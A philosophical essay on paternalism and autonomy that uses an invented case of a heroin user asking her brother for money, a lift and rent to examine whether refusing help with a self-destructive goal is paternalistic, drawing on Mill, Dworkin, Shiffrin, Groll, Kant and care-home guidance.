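# Paternalistic help and respect for autonomy: when to decline to assist a self-destructive goal

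## The question and its basic terms

Paternalism means limiting or overriding a person's choice without their consent, for their own good. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about when this is permissible, mostly in relation to laws such as helmet rules, drug bans and compulsory pensions. The same problem arises between two people when one asks the other for help with a self-destructive goal, meaning one whose pursuit will foreseeably do its holder serious and lasting harm. The person asked then has to weigh the other's authority over their own life against that harm.

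### Dana and Leo

In an invented case, Dana has used heroin every day for six years. One evening she asks her brother Leo for 200 dollars to buy heroin, a lift to her dealer, and a month's rent on a room. She tells him what the money is for. Leo thinks heroin is ruining her, and she knows he thinks so.

Leo can assist by handing over the cash, driving the car and paying the landlord. He can assist with a warning by doing the same things after telling her what he expects to happen. He can decline, withholding his own help but leaving her free to find the money elsewhere and take the bus. Or he can prevent her, acting to stop her from doing what she could otherwise do, for example by taking her phone so that she can't reach the dealer, or by locking the door.

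He doesn't have to give the same answer to all three requests. He could pay for the room and refuse the 200 dollars. Declining also doesn't mean breaking off contact, since a brother who refuses the money can still visit on Sunday.

Philosophers have studied declining less than the other three responses, largely because the subject developed around the state, and people don't ask legislatures for personal help as they ask each other. Gerald Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism*, which many later writers start from, lists sixteen examples of paternalism, all of them laws or legal rules, including bans on swimming without a lifeguard, limits on interest rates and laws against duelling. The example closest to a refusal of help is a court that won't uphold a contract for perpetual servitude.

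Birks (2021), in *Sex, Love, and Paternalism*, points out that paternalism between private individuals remains underexplored. Declining to help is only one part of that topic, and much of the work on friends and partners concerns a different question, whether closeness makes interference easier to defend. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* (2018), adds the relationship between the two people to the usual considerations, such as how far ignorance, drink or mental disorder has impaired the person's choice. Baumann and Betzler (2025), in *Paternalism in Friendship*, reply that in the standard cases friendship doesn't settle whether interference is permissible, and only makes it morally better or worse. Declining to help is also hard to classify as paternalism, because most accounts of paternalism involve interference of some kind, and it isn't obvious that refusing someone money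 interferes with them.

### Dworkin's definition

In 1971 Dworkin defined paternalism, roughly, as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only the good of the person coerced. His later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, is wider. It drops the reference to coercion, adds autonomy to liberty, and covers omissions as well as acts. On this version, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when three conditions hold:

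1. Z, or the omission of Z, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that this will improve Y's welfare, or keep it from falling, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

Suppose Leo takes Dana's phone. He has taken away an option she had, without her consent and for her sake. This is paternalism on any account. It remains paternalism even if the plan backfires, because the third condition concerns only what Leo believes.

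The consent condition covers more than acting against someone's stated wishes. If Leo flushes Dana's heroin down the toilet while she sleeps, she has neither agreed nor objected, but he has still acted without her consent.

The word "only" in the third condition causes more trouble. Leo may take the phone for Dana's good and also because the dealer frightens him. Read strictly, Dworkin's definition then excludes his act, and Dworkin wonders whether the condition is too strong. Birks requires only that the other person's wellbeing be the sole or primary reason. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, describes a different approach, which is to classify reasons instead of actions. Leo's concern for Dana would then be a paternalistic reason for taking the phone, and his fear of the dealer a non-paternalistic reason for the same act. This handles mixed motives well, but we could never call the act itself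 paternalistic, which is how most people want to use the word.

Dworkin prefers to keep moral judgement out of the definition of paternalism where possible. Two people can then agree that Leo has treated Dana paternalistically but disagree about whether he did wrong.

### Mill's principle and the unsafe bridge

The classic objection to paternalism is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) argues that society may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as a form of coercion, as well as the force of law. He thought that if a course of action will hurt someone, others have good reason to argue with him, persuade him or entreat him, but not to compel him or punish him for going ahead.

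So Leo is free to plead with Dana all night. Mill made no exception for drugs. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he lists the ban on importing opium into China among the laws that infringe the buyer's liberty.

Dworkin finds two arguments behind the principle. One is utilitarian: people generally know their own interests best and care about them most, so outsiders who interfere will usually do it badly. The other is that choosing for oneself has a value that doesn't depend on the wisdom of the choice, and that coercing an adult for his own good denies his standing as an independent person. The difference matters for a case like Dana's because the utilitarian argument supports only a presumption, which evidence about a particular person could defeat. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the claim that people know their own interests best. According to Grill, Hart complained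 that Mill was too optimistic about people's judgment of their own interests, given passing desires, inner compulsion and inattention to consequences. Such evidence weakens the argument from independence much less, though it may raise the question of whether the choice was really the person's own.

Mill did allow one sort of forcible rescue. If someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back. Mill argues that this hardly restricts the man's freedom, because freedom means doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall into the water.

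The permission is narrower than it looks. If the bridge is merely risky, then only the walker can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, and bystanders should warn him and let him pass. Mill makes exceptions for a child, for someone delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect. (Whether six years of daily heroin use puts Dana in that last group depends on how voluntary choices in addiction are, which is disputed.)

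### Soft and hard, weak and strong

Later writers have sorted paternalists by what they would do in such cases. Soft paternalism is the view that one may interfere only when a person's choice isn't voluntary or informed, or to find out whether it is. Birks gives the example of a very drunk person trying to climb a steep wall to reach a rooftop bar. A soft paternalist would pull him down, but would have no ground for stopping him tomorrow if he were sober and knew the danger. Hard paternalism is the view that one may sometimes interfere even with a voluntary and informed choice. A hard paternalist might defend giving life-saving treatment to a competent patient who has refused it with full knowledge of the consequences.

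Writers use these labels somewhat differently. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, applies them to acts of interference, according to whether the person interfered with is competent. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, treats soft paternalism as a doctrine about when interference can be right. Some economists use "soft" just to mean gentle. Arneson's sense is the one that matters for Leo, who has to decide what to do.

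Paternalism can also be weak or strong, depending on what the paternalist is trying to correct. A weak paternalist thinks it legitimate to interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a weak paternalist may force a driver to wear a seat belt if the driver really prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist thinks that people's ends can themselves be mistaken, and that it is legitimate to interfere with those too. If a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in his hair to his safety, the strong paternalist will still make him wear a helmet.

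Dworkin applies only the soft and hard views to Mill's bridge example. We can infer from the seat belt and helmet examples what weak and strong paternalists would do there. The views are easier to compare if we imagine three different walkers on the bridge, all sane, sober and about to fall unless someone stops them.

| The walker | Soft paternalist | Hard paternalist | Weak paternalist | Strong paternalist |
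|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the bridge is rotten and can't hear a warning | Holds him, explains, then lets him choose | Holds him | Holds him, since he wants to reach the other side | Holds him |
| Knows, wants to get home alive, but can't be bothered to walk to the safe bridge | Lets him go | May hold him | May hold him, since crossing defeats his own aim | May hold him |
| Knows, and has calmly decided to die | Lets him go | May hold him | Lets him go, since the means suits the end | May hold him, if the end is a mistaken one |

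Everyone agrees about the walker who doesn't know, but the lazy walker shows the difference between soft and weak paternalism, which sound alike. He is informed and acting voluntarily, so a soft paternalist has no grounds to stop him. A weak paternalist does, because the man is about to wreck his own plan. Someone who stops him for that reason is a weak paternalist about ends and a hard paternalist about voluntary choice, and the two positions are consistent.

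Dana could resemble either of the walkers who know. If she most wants to be well and heroin is defeating that, even a weak paternalist may have grounds to intervene, but if she most wants heroin, only a strong paternalist may. Leo can't tell from her request for 200 dollars which she wants most.

### Autonomy and welfare

Autonomy is a person's capacity to make decisions about their own life, and their authority over those decisions. The capacity comes in degrees, and drink, panic or withdrawal can lower it. The authority concerns whose decision it is. Grill calls Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) arguably the most influential modern work on paternalism. Feinberg held that a person's life belongs to that person alone. In a passage Groll quotes, he concludes that each person must therefore be the one to decide about it, "for better or worse", where the choice doesn't directly violate anyone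 else's interests.

Liberty is narrower than autonomy and usually means the range of options open to someone. Leo reduces Dana's liberty if he locks the door. If he falsely tells her that the police have arrested her dealer, she can still leave, but he has substituted his judgement for hers.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them, and people disagree about what that consists of. On a subjective theory, nothing is good for Dana unless she finds it good, while on a more objective one, her health matters to her welfare whether or not she cares about it. Even the subjective theory allows for paternalism, because people can choose badly by their own standards. Grill describes a person who agrees that compulsory treatment would do them more good than harm but still refuses it out of fear.

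Of Dana's three requests, the one for 200 dollars brings these two values into the clearest conflict. What Dana puts into her body is her decision, and she has been honest about it, so respect for her autonomy gives Leo some reason to leave the choice to her. Concern for her welfare gives him a reason to keep the money, if he is right about what heroin is doing to her.

But concern for Dana's autonomy may also give Leo a reason to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an argument for restricting a person's autonomy now to protect it later, with mind-destroying drugs as the example, and compares it with Mill's case against letting people sell themselves into slavery. If another six years of heroin would leave Dana less able to run her own life, a brother who cared only about her autonomy would still hesitate to give her the cash. Some philosophers also count making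 one's own decisions as part of a good life. On that view, Leo's interference itself takes something away from Dana's welfare, and he has to subtract that from whatever she gains by it.

The lift would help her make the same purchase, but its effect on her welfare depends on what she'll do without it, which Leo may not know. If she'd go anyway, refusing doesn't protect her and leaves her with a long walk at night. If she'd stay at home, refusing might keep her from taking that evening's dose. She has the same authority over the decision in both cases.

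Unlike Dana's other requests, the room is something most people would call good for her. She would sleep indoors, and being rested would help her make decisions of any kind, so by paying for it Leo could improve her capacity for autonomy as well as respect her authority. But she could also inject there with nobody around to call an ambulance. Leo might therefore have more reason to worry about her safety if he pays the rent than if he drives the car, even though the rent buys no heroin.

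## Whether declining to help is paternalistic

If Leo keeps his 200 dollars because he thinks heroin is ruining Dana, he acts for her good without her agreement. But the money is his, and she can still look for money elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether such a refusal is paternalistic and whether it wrongs Dana.

### Two sets of car keys

Groll uses two cases to examine the problem. Fatima loves loud live music and has ignored her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs at shows. When the grindcore band Napalm Death comes to town, her friend Rob, worried about her hearing, hides her car keys, and she misses the concert.

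In the other version, Fatima can get to the concert only by borrowing Rob's car. Rob knows she'll take it with or without his permission, so he hides his own keys.

Whichever keys Rob hides, he acts without Fatima's consent and only for her good, so he meets two of the three conditions in Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy definition of paternalism. The remaining condition is interference, and he plainly interferes with her liberty when he hides her keys, because she was free to drive her own car and now she can't.

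It is less clear that Rob interferes with Fatima by hiding his own keys. If liberty is just what a person is able to do, he has reduced hers by closing off a way to reach the concert. But by that definition, everyone who locks a car reduces the liberty of anyone who would have taken it. If liberty is what a person is entitled to do, Rob hasn't reduced Fatima's, since she was never entitled to his car. Dworkin could still say that Rob interferes with her autonomy. In a passage from 1988 that Groll quotes, Dworkin describes paternalism as an attempt to substitute one person's judgement for another's, for the other's benefit. Rob seems to do that whether he hides her keys or his own.

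Leo's position is a little better than Rob's. Rob refuses to lend the car and also prevents Fatima from taking it, and she has no other way to get there. Leo only keeps his own money. Begon (2016), in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, discusses a closer match to Leo's case, from the political philosopher Jonathan Quong. Quong imagines refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that they will spend it on a heroin habit. He regards the refusal as paternalistic and thinks that a good definition of paternalism has to include it.

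### Shiffrin's definition

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a definition in 2000 that covers refusals directly. It applies to omissions as well as acts. In the version Groll quotes, A behaves paternalistically towards B when A's behaviour

1. aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on B or on the matters that are legitimately hers to decide;
2. substitutes A's judgement or agency for B's;
3. is directed at B's own interests, or at matters legitimately within her control; and
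4. rests on A's belief that A's judgement or agency in those matters is, or probably is, in some respect better than B's.

On this view, paternalism doesn't require interference and depends instead on why A acts. Shiffrin's example, as Begon reports it, is a request for help with putting up some shelves. If you refuse because you think your friend ought to learn carpentry and won't do it without a push, you have treated her paternalistically, though you haven't coerced her or taken anything from her. If you refuse because you'd rather spend Saturday doing something else, you haven't treated her paternalistically, even though she goes without your help in both cases.

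Leo's refusal fits all four conditions if he keeps the money because he trusts his own judgement about heroin over Dana's. It also fits if Dana says that heroin is ruining her and that she means to stop, and Leo doubts only that she can. Shiffrin counts distrust of a person's will as well as of her judgement, so she would call it paternalistic to hide the cigarettes of someone who has said he wants to quit.

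Shiffrin thinks an act can be paternalistic towards someone even if it isn't meant to benefit them. In her view, a park ranger acts paternalistically towards a climber by stopping the climb for the sake of the climber's spouse, who would be grief-stricken by an accident. If Leo kept the 200 dollars only to spare their mother a funeral, she could say the same of him. According to Begon, few philosophers share that intuition, and Dworkin's definition would exclude the case.

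Quong thinks Shiffrin's definition fails in his £50 case. The money is his, so he controls what happens to it, and he infers that Shiffrin can't call the refusal paternalistic. Begon replies that the refusal is aimed at what the friend does to his own body, which is within the friend's control. This seems right, because Shiffrin's conditions concern the matter that the refuser is trying to influence, and he can use his own money to try to influence other people's affairs.

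On Quong's own definition, A acts paternalistically toward B when A tries to improve B's welfare or promote her interests or values, and does so because of a negative judgement about B's ability to make the right decision or manage her situation. He makes an exception for people who blamelessly lack information, since noticing that someone doesn't know something isn't a negative judgement about their abilities. If Leo had heard that the dealer's latest batch was contaminated and held on to the money until he could tell Dana, Quong wouldn't call that paternalistic. But Dana has used heroin for six years and knows much more about it than Leo does.

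So a refusal can be paternalistic in its motive, but it doesn't follow that Leo has done anything wrong. Shiffrin says that a person can act within her own rights and still behave paternalistically, if she acts purely out of disrespect for someone else's agency. Groll finds this confusing. He thinks it natural to say that if certain matters are legitimately under Dana's control, she has a claim against anyone who tries to substitute their judgement for hers.

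### Groll's argument from rights

Groll wants to show that paternalism towards competent adults is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh it. He thinks it is wrong because it always violates a right. But when Rob hides his own keys, he doesn't seem to violate any right of Fatima's, so Groll has to identify a right that Rob does violate.

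Groll argues that every paternalistic act must violate the same right. If different acts violated different rights, it would be a remarkable coincidence that each of them violated one. The obvious candidate, Mill's and Feinberg's idea that people are sovereign over their private affairs, doesn't cover Fatima's trip in Rob's car, because the trip isn't her private affair. Very few actions concern only the person who performs them. So Groll asks why Rob is stepping in, rather than whether Fatima's conduct is her own business.

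1. A competent adult has the right to be the only person who acts only, or overridingly, for the sake of her own good. Anyone else needs her authorisation.
2. Fatima is a competent adult.
3. Rob hides his keys only, or overridingly, for the sake of Fatima's good.
4. Fatima hasn't authorised him to do this.
5. Therefore Rob violates her right, even though the keys are his.

The story supplies every premise except the first, which Groll doesn't claim to have proved. He suggests that the right might protect some important interest or come from people's standing as rational creatures who set their own ends, and he leaves the choice open. His main support for the premise is that it fits our reactions. It would explain why there seems to be something wrong with hiding either set of keys, and why a father who keeps a ten-year-old Fatima home from the same concert does nothing wrong.

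He also argues that rival accounts implicitly rely on a right of this kind. On one such account, paternalists substitute their judgement for someone else's. But when an ice hockey coach replaces one winger with another, he doesn't take anything that belonged to the player coming off. Substituting your judgement for Fatima's sounds objectionable only because we assume the judgement was hers to make.

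I think this last argument is a bigger problem for Groll's view than he admits, because hiding the keys involves two judgements. Fatima is entitled to judge whether she should risk her hearing, but Rob is entitled to judge whether he should lend his own car.

The right gives Dana no claim to the 200 dollars, only a claim that Leo not keep it for her sake. He could therefore respect her right by handing over the money or by deciding that he would rather have new shoes. It would be strange if Dana had a serious complaint against a brother who keeps the money because he is frightened for her, but none against one who keeps it to buy shoes.

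Some philosophers think that withholding what is yours wrongs nobody. Groll cites the libertarian Peter Vallentyne, who thinks Rob's hiding his own keys is a straightforward counterexample to the claim that hard paternalism always violates someone's rights. Vallentyne's view is compatible with a weaker claim Groll also describes, that whenever paternalism is wrong, it's wrong because it violates a right. Rob would then act wrongly in hiding Fatima's keys but not in hiding his own. Groll thinks Feinberg would probably go further and deny that Rob is a paternalist when he hides his own keys, since he doesn't limit Fatima's liberty and so doesn't interfere with her. Kant also allowed people to refuse others things those others have no right to.

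Leo can answer the complaint that he owed Dana the money by pointing out that it was his, but she might have other complaints. A man might leave a friend off the guest list for a party because he thinks she can't handle alcohol. The house and the wine are his, but she may still resent being left out. She would be objecting to how he thinks of her and to his acting on it, which is roughly what Shiffrin has in mind. Showing that he violated her rights would take a further argument.

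### Gifts and surprise parties

Groll's first premise faces an obvious difficulty. People often act mainly for each other's good without asking first, as when they give presents, throw surprise parties or donate to charities. If each of us has the right to be the only one who acts solely for our own good, all these people seem to be violating somebody's rights.

Groll replies that they normally have implicit authorisation. When he gives to Oxfam, he assumes that the recipients want the help, and if he learned that they didn't, he would stop and think. Throwing a surprise party for a friend starts to become objectionable if the host knows she hates them or doesn't care whether she does. Couples give each other wider permission, he says, because part of being in such a relationship is that each partner gets some open-ended authority to look after the other. Students likewise authorise a professor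 to set up a course partly for their benefit, so the professor can insist on a first draft that they would rather not write.

A sister might give a brother some of this latitude. Dana may be glad, on the whole, that Leo looks out for her, and he doesn't need to ask before he brings soup. But implicit authorisation is a presumption about what someone would welcome, and Dana has just told Leo what she would welcome. Groll adds that even partners can't do just anything for each other's good. So Groll's reply about gifts doesn't help Leo unless Dana agreed to such refusals earlier.

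Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, argues that Groll's right wrongly rules out some ordinary gifts. Sam has mentioned to his co-worker Amy that he enjoys reading, so she buys him a book for his birthday. She correctly believes the present is welcome, but she has acted mainly for Sam's good, which Groll's right forbids unless Sam has waived it. Treating the gift as a permissible infringement doesn't remove the problem, because we usually still owe something, such as an apology, to a person whose right we permissibly infringe, and nobody thinks Amy should apologise for the book. It is also doubtful that Sam has waived the right, since he hasn't said so and people don't usually give co-workers this kind of authority.

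I find this persuasive. Groll could insist that the right doesn't apply to welcome gifts, but then the right begins to look like a right not to have one's wishes ignored, which has little to do with acting for someone's good.

Sheintul draws that conclusion. In a second version of the story, Sam tells Amy that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, but Amy thinks he's missing out and gives him one anyway. Here she does wrong him, because she ignored a decision that was his to make. Sheintul suggests that if paternalism violates any single right, it is a right against other people taking over matters within one's own legitimate control, for example by intruding on, circumventing or ignoring one's decisions. (She doesn't commit to the view that this right exists.) She thinks Rob violates it when he hides his own keys, since Fatima's hearing is Fatima's concern.

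It's doubtful whether Leo would. Sam asked to be left alone, and Amy could comply by doing nothing, whereas Dana asks Leo to do something. By saying no, he doesn't take over her decision about heroin, because she can still make that decision and act on it the same evening. Rob comes closer to taking over Fatima's decision, because his car is her only way to the concert. If Sheintul is right, whether a refusal infringes anyone's rights may depend on the person's other options as well as on what the refuser is thinking.

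### Acting on a low opinion of someone's choices

Shiffrin and Quong both fault the paternalist's attitude. For Quong, acting on a poor opinion of an adult's ability to run her life means treating her, at least for the moment, as if she lacked that ability, and so as an inferior. Dana might well feel that Leo is treating her this way, but his opinion of her choices isn't obviously an insult if it is correct.

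Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, can't see what could be morally objectionable about believing that another person is likely to choose badly, if the belief is true and the evidence supports it. Leo has watched Dana for six years, and we wouldn't ask him to believe something false about her to show respect.

Enoch concludes that the wrong must lie in acting on the belief. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) describes how Enoch applies this to Quong's loan. The friend asks why his spending is the lender's business. If the lender still refuses for the friend's own good, he fails to give due weight to the friend's autonomy. Enoch thinks autonomy supplies an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Joseph Raz, the philosopher who developed the idea, gave the example of Ann, a banker who has to decide about a deal after an exhausting day.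 Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, but it gives her a reason not to act on her own judgement tonight. In the same way, Leo could be right about what heroin is doing to Dana and still have to disregard that when he decides about the money, though he could refuse because he needs it for his gas bill.

Van Oosterum doubts that this is right. Exclusionary reasons don't compete in weight with the reasons they exclude, so if autonomy excludes concern for someone's welfare, it does so however much is at stake. He adapts a case of Richard Arneson's, in which a sane young man called Tom decides to kill himself out of pique over some disappointment, such as losing a rabbit at an adoption centre to another customer. Tom knows that he'll probably change his mind. Most of us would stop him for his own sake. Enoch could say that autonomy usually excludes concern for welfare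 but can lose to it when the stakes are high enough. But then autonomy is competing in weight with welfare, and we may as well say that respect for autonomy is one strong reason among others, which is van Oosterum's own view. He grants, though, that autonomy feels more compelling when a friend asks for money than it does in Tom's case.

The simpler view is also more plausible in Leo's case. Heroin might kill Dana, and it would be surprising if her brother had to treat that as irrelevant when deciding what to do with his own money.

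Begon summarises a different objection to accounts based on motive, from Peter de Marneffe. Governments constantly substitute their judgement for ours, often for reasons unrelated to our own good. A speed limit replaces each driver's view of a safe speed with the state's, largely to protect other people, and few drivers feel insulted. It implies only that drivers make mistakes, which is true. So if substituting judgement is insulting, the insult isn't unique to paternalism. De Marneffe objects to paternalism only when it restricts a particularly valuable liberty or undermines a central capacity. By that standard Dana has little to complain about, since she has no liberty to spend Leo's money. Groll, who used to explain the wrong of paternalism by its disrespectful motive, says that Enoch and de Marneffe have mostly persuaded him to give up that view.

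De Marneffe also points out that a definition based on motive is too easy to escape. If only the motive counts, then anyone who acts from some other motive isn't a paternalist, however weakly that motive justifies the act. And an excellent non-paternalistic justification doesn't clear someone who wasn't moved by it. Leo may have several good reasons for keeping 200 dollars, but if he acts on none of them, Shiffrin will still call him a paternalist.

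One way around this is to look at what the refusal communicates. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, argues that paternalism expresses the idea that the actor knows better than the other person, and that it is wrong in the way an insult is wrong. Cornell says that whether an act is permissible doesn't generally depend on the intention behind it, but that we usually shouldn't say insulting things to people. If so, how Leo refuses would matter quite a lot. "You can't be trusted with money" and "I'm not going to pay for that" have the same effect on Dana's finances, but only the first expresses Leo's opinion of her ability to look after herself.

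### Refusing to take part

If Leo says "I'm not going to pay for that," he may have a different reason for refusing. He may not want to contribute to what happens to Dana, whether or not refusing does her any good. His concern would then be complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a harm by knowingly contributing to it. Groll notes that if Rob's main concern, or an equal one, is to avoid implicating himself in the damage to Fatima's hearing, hiding the keys may not be straightforwardly paternalistic.

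Shiffrin developed the idea for contract law. Courts sometimes decline to enforce contracts with exploitative or grossly one-sided terms, and critics call this paternalistic because the exploited party agreed to the terms. On Begon's account, Shiffrin replies that people who make a contract have no right to unqualified help in upholding it. The state may refuse because it doesn't want to be involved in exploitation, even if it doesn't think the exploited party is bad at making decisions.

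De Marneffe's worry about easy escapes applies here too, because Leo could claim he is avoiding complicity when he really hopes to keep Dana off heroin. Suppose he knows for certain that if he says no, a neighbour will give Dana the 200 dollars ten minutes later. He then has no reason to refuse if he only wanted to protect her, but he still has one if he wanted no part in it. Similarly, a tattooist who won't tattoo faces may not care whether his customer's face stays bare, and may even refer her to a studio that tattoos them. Someone who merely wants no part in a harm also doesn't need threats or ultimatums, since he isn't trying to change what the other person does.

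Dana knows the risks and asks anyway, and her consent might seem to leave Leo with nothing to be complicit in. Feinberg held that harm to which someone voluntarily consents is never a good reason for criminal prohibition, as Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Something similar seems true between brother and sister. If Dana's choice is voluntary and she overdoses on heroin that Leo paid for, she can't easily say that he wronged her by giving her what she asked for. Here her case differs from the exploitative contract, where the court would be lending its power to one person's mistreatment of another. Dana isn't mistreating anybody. (The dealer may be, and she can't consent on behalf of the people he hurts.)

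But Leo can have a reason to avoid contributing to a harm even when it wrongs no one. If the dose killed his sister, he would have paid for it, and her having asked for it wouldn't be much comfort. Her consent permits him to help and removes the complaint she might have had if he did, but it gives her no new complaint if he declines. If craving or withdrawal has made her choice less than voluntary, her consent counts for less and the case for declining is stronger.

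Leo still relies on his own opinion of what is good for Dana, since he wouldn't mind contributing to something he thought harmless. A critic might therefore call his refusal to help paternalistic. But he uses that opinion to decide what he himself will do, and he has to use somebody's opinion for that.

Leo can be responsible for harm caused by his loan even if Dana could have got the money elsewhere. Some people disagree, because the harm would have happened without him. But if ten people were each willing to lend her the money, that reasoning would excuse whichever of them did. Still, it does seem worse to lend her money she couldn't have got otherwise. If the neighbour really is ready to lend it, Leo's refusal does little except keep him uninvolved. He should then consider how refusing would affect Dana, who would be worse off if she had to borrow from a violent lender instead.

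How much Leo's refusal controls Dana also depends on whether she could get help elsewhere. If he is the only possible source, his help would contribute most to the harm, so he has the strongest reason not to take part. But his refusal then decides the matter for Dana, much as Rob decides it for Fatima. If plenty of others would help, his refusal doesn't control what she does, and his help would contribute less to the harm.

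Dana's three requests also differ in how directly Leo would contribute. She would need only one more transaction to turn the 200 dollars into heroin, and she has told him that's what it's for. The lift probably contributes less, since there's a bus, yet many people would rather hand over cash than sit in the car outside a dealer's flat. Leo would be taking part in the errand and would have to wait while she went in. The money is worse if the worry is about the effect of his help, but the lift may be worse if the worry is about his taking part.

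Paying the rent contributes least directly to Dana's heroin use. A room has plenty of other uses, and her plan to buy the drug doesn't depend on it. If she injects there, Leo will have foreseen it but not intended to help her do it. However, if she has enough money for the rent and would have paid it herself, a month's rent from Leo frees the same sum for heroin, even if he pays the landlord directly. Leo can't tell how much he'd be contributing until he knows what she would have done without his help.

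### Cigarettes and soft food

Staff in care homes regularly face these problems, and under worse conditions. *Helping Residents Live at Risk* (2003) concerns residents of long-term care facilities and rehabilitation hospitals who ask staff for help with things the staff consider harmful on balance. For example, someone with a respiratory illness asks for a cigarette, or a diabetic asks for alcohol. A resident who has trouble swallowing asks for food or drink by mouth, which could choke her, and another who is likely to fall asks for her walker.

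A nurse who leaves a resident's walker on the far side of the room can't plausibly describe this as declining to help. The walker belongs to the resident, just as the keys belong to Fatima, so he is keeping her from her own property. If she can't get up without it, he is also preventing her from walking.

The other requests look more like Leo's, but the argument from ownership is much weaker here. A care worker doesn't own his time on shift the way Leo owns his money, because the home employs him to help residents with things they can't manage alone. The residents also have few alternatives. Dana can leave and ask someone else, but a man who can't leave his bed or hold a lighter can smoke only if somebody helps him. If all the staff decline, he is in effect banned from smoking.

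The worker's contribution can also be more direct than anything Dana asks of Leo. If a resident can't lift a spoon, the worker has to put the food in her mouth himself. If she chokes, swallowing is the only choice she made between his act and the harm. It is hard to deny that he has a reason of his own to refuse, even if she fully understands the danger and has asked him three times.

Care Inspectorate Wales (2018), the Welsh regulator, says it would not ordinarily expect care workers to help people smoke, because of the risks to health and the risk of fire. It allows such help if there is a good reason for it, it is part of an agreed plan, and the managers know about it. The home must record the help in the resident's care plan and risk assessment, and wherever possible should look for ways to reduce the danger, such as e-cigarettes. These grounds are only partly paternalistic, because a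 fire can also kill other people in the home. The inspectorate also advises homes to limit non-smokers' exposure to second-hand smoke.

An agreed plan may also help when staff disagree, which is the other problem that *Helping Residents Live at Risk* raises. Suppose one nurse won't light a cigarette for a man with emphysema and a colleague will. If the nurse only wants to stay out of it, he can let the colleague light it. If he tries to persuade the colleague to refuse, or hides the lighter before going off shift, he is trying to stop the man from smoking.

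## What a helper owes to goals they think mistaken

Leo can be within his rights to keep his money and still let Dana down. Most people think they owe others some help, and family and friends a good deal of it. It's harder to say whether they owe help with a goal they think is a mistake.

### Kant on other people's happiness

Immanuel Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that everyone has a duty to pursue two ends, their own perfection and other people's happiness. Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* why these can't be swapped. We have no duty to seek our own happiness, because we want it anyway. We also have no duty to perfect other people, because a person's perfection consists in setting her own ends by her own idea of duty, and nobody else can do that for her. Leo can help if Dana tries to become a better person, but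 she has to do it herself.

Two passages in Kant, cited here by volume and page of the standard German edition, bear directly on Leo's choice. At 6:454 Kant writes that, except with young children and the insane, he can do good to others only by following their concept of happiness, not his own. At 6:388 he again leaves it to others to decide what belongs to their happiness, but adds that he may refuse them many things they think will make them happy if he disagrees and they have no right to demand those things as their own.

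The two passages are consistent, although Leo's opinion that heroin won't make Dana happy may seem irrelevant if she decides what her happiness consists of. The first passage is about what counts as benefiting someone, and Kant's example of getting it wrong is forcing a gift on them. Leo can't buy Dana a gym membership she doesn't want and call it beneficence on the ground that exercise makes sensible people happy. The second passage is about which of her goals he has to help with. Kant calls beneficence a wide duty. It requires us to make other people's happiness our end, but it can't specify exactly how, or how much, we should promote it. A helper therefore has to choose among the other person's goals, and Kant lets him consider which he thinks will make her happy. Baron and Fahmy point out that Kant doesn't say the helper has a duty to choose this way.

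Leo may refuse Dana's request for 200 dollars and pay the rent, since she wants both the money and the rent paid. But he may not spend the 200 dollars on something she never asked for and tell her it was the help she needed.

Suppose Dana lent Leo 200 dollars and now wants it back to buy heroin. Because of the clause about rights, the permission at 6:388 doesn't cover keeping the money, which is hers. Leo would need some other justification, such as evidence that she is in no state to decide.

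When nobody has a right to the help, the helper's permission to decline is very wide, perhaps too wide. Suppose an uncle will pay for his nephew's law school and a flat near the courts, but not for art school or a studio. The nephew wants all of these things to some extent, so the uncle never forces a gift on him. After ten years, the uncle may still have turned him into the nephew he wanted. Kant could reply that the uncle's duty is to make his nephew's happiness his end, and that a man who only ever supports the plans he would have chosen himself probably hasn't done that. This seems right, but it means we can't tell from a single refusal whether a helper has done his duty.

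Two further passages give Leo reasons to refuse. At 6:450 Kant describes the duty of love as a duty to make other people's ends one's own, provided that they aren't immoral. He also believed in duties to oneself, and elsewhere in the book he condemns stupefying oneself with drink or opium as a breach of one. By Kant's standards, Leo therefore has no duty to share Dana's aim of taking a drug. Most readers today would take the proviso to exclude helping her burgle a house but not helping her take a drug, and people who don't believe in duties to oneself can't use Kant's argument.

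Kant says at 6:394 that we should not do anything that could tempt someone into an act for which their conscience might later pain them. If Dana has often told Leo that she despises herself the morning after using heroin, he shouldn't leave cash on the kitchen table. This argument depends on Dana's conscience, not Leo's, so it gives him no reason to refuse if she has no regrets.

Kant also cared about how people help. He warned rich benefactors against seeming to want the recipient in their debt, because this humbles people in their own eyes. Leo could pay the rent and still undermine the help by lecturing the recipient when he gives them the cheque.

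### How much a strong wish counts

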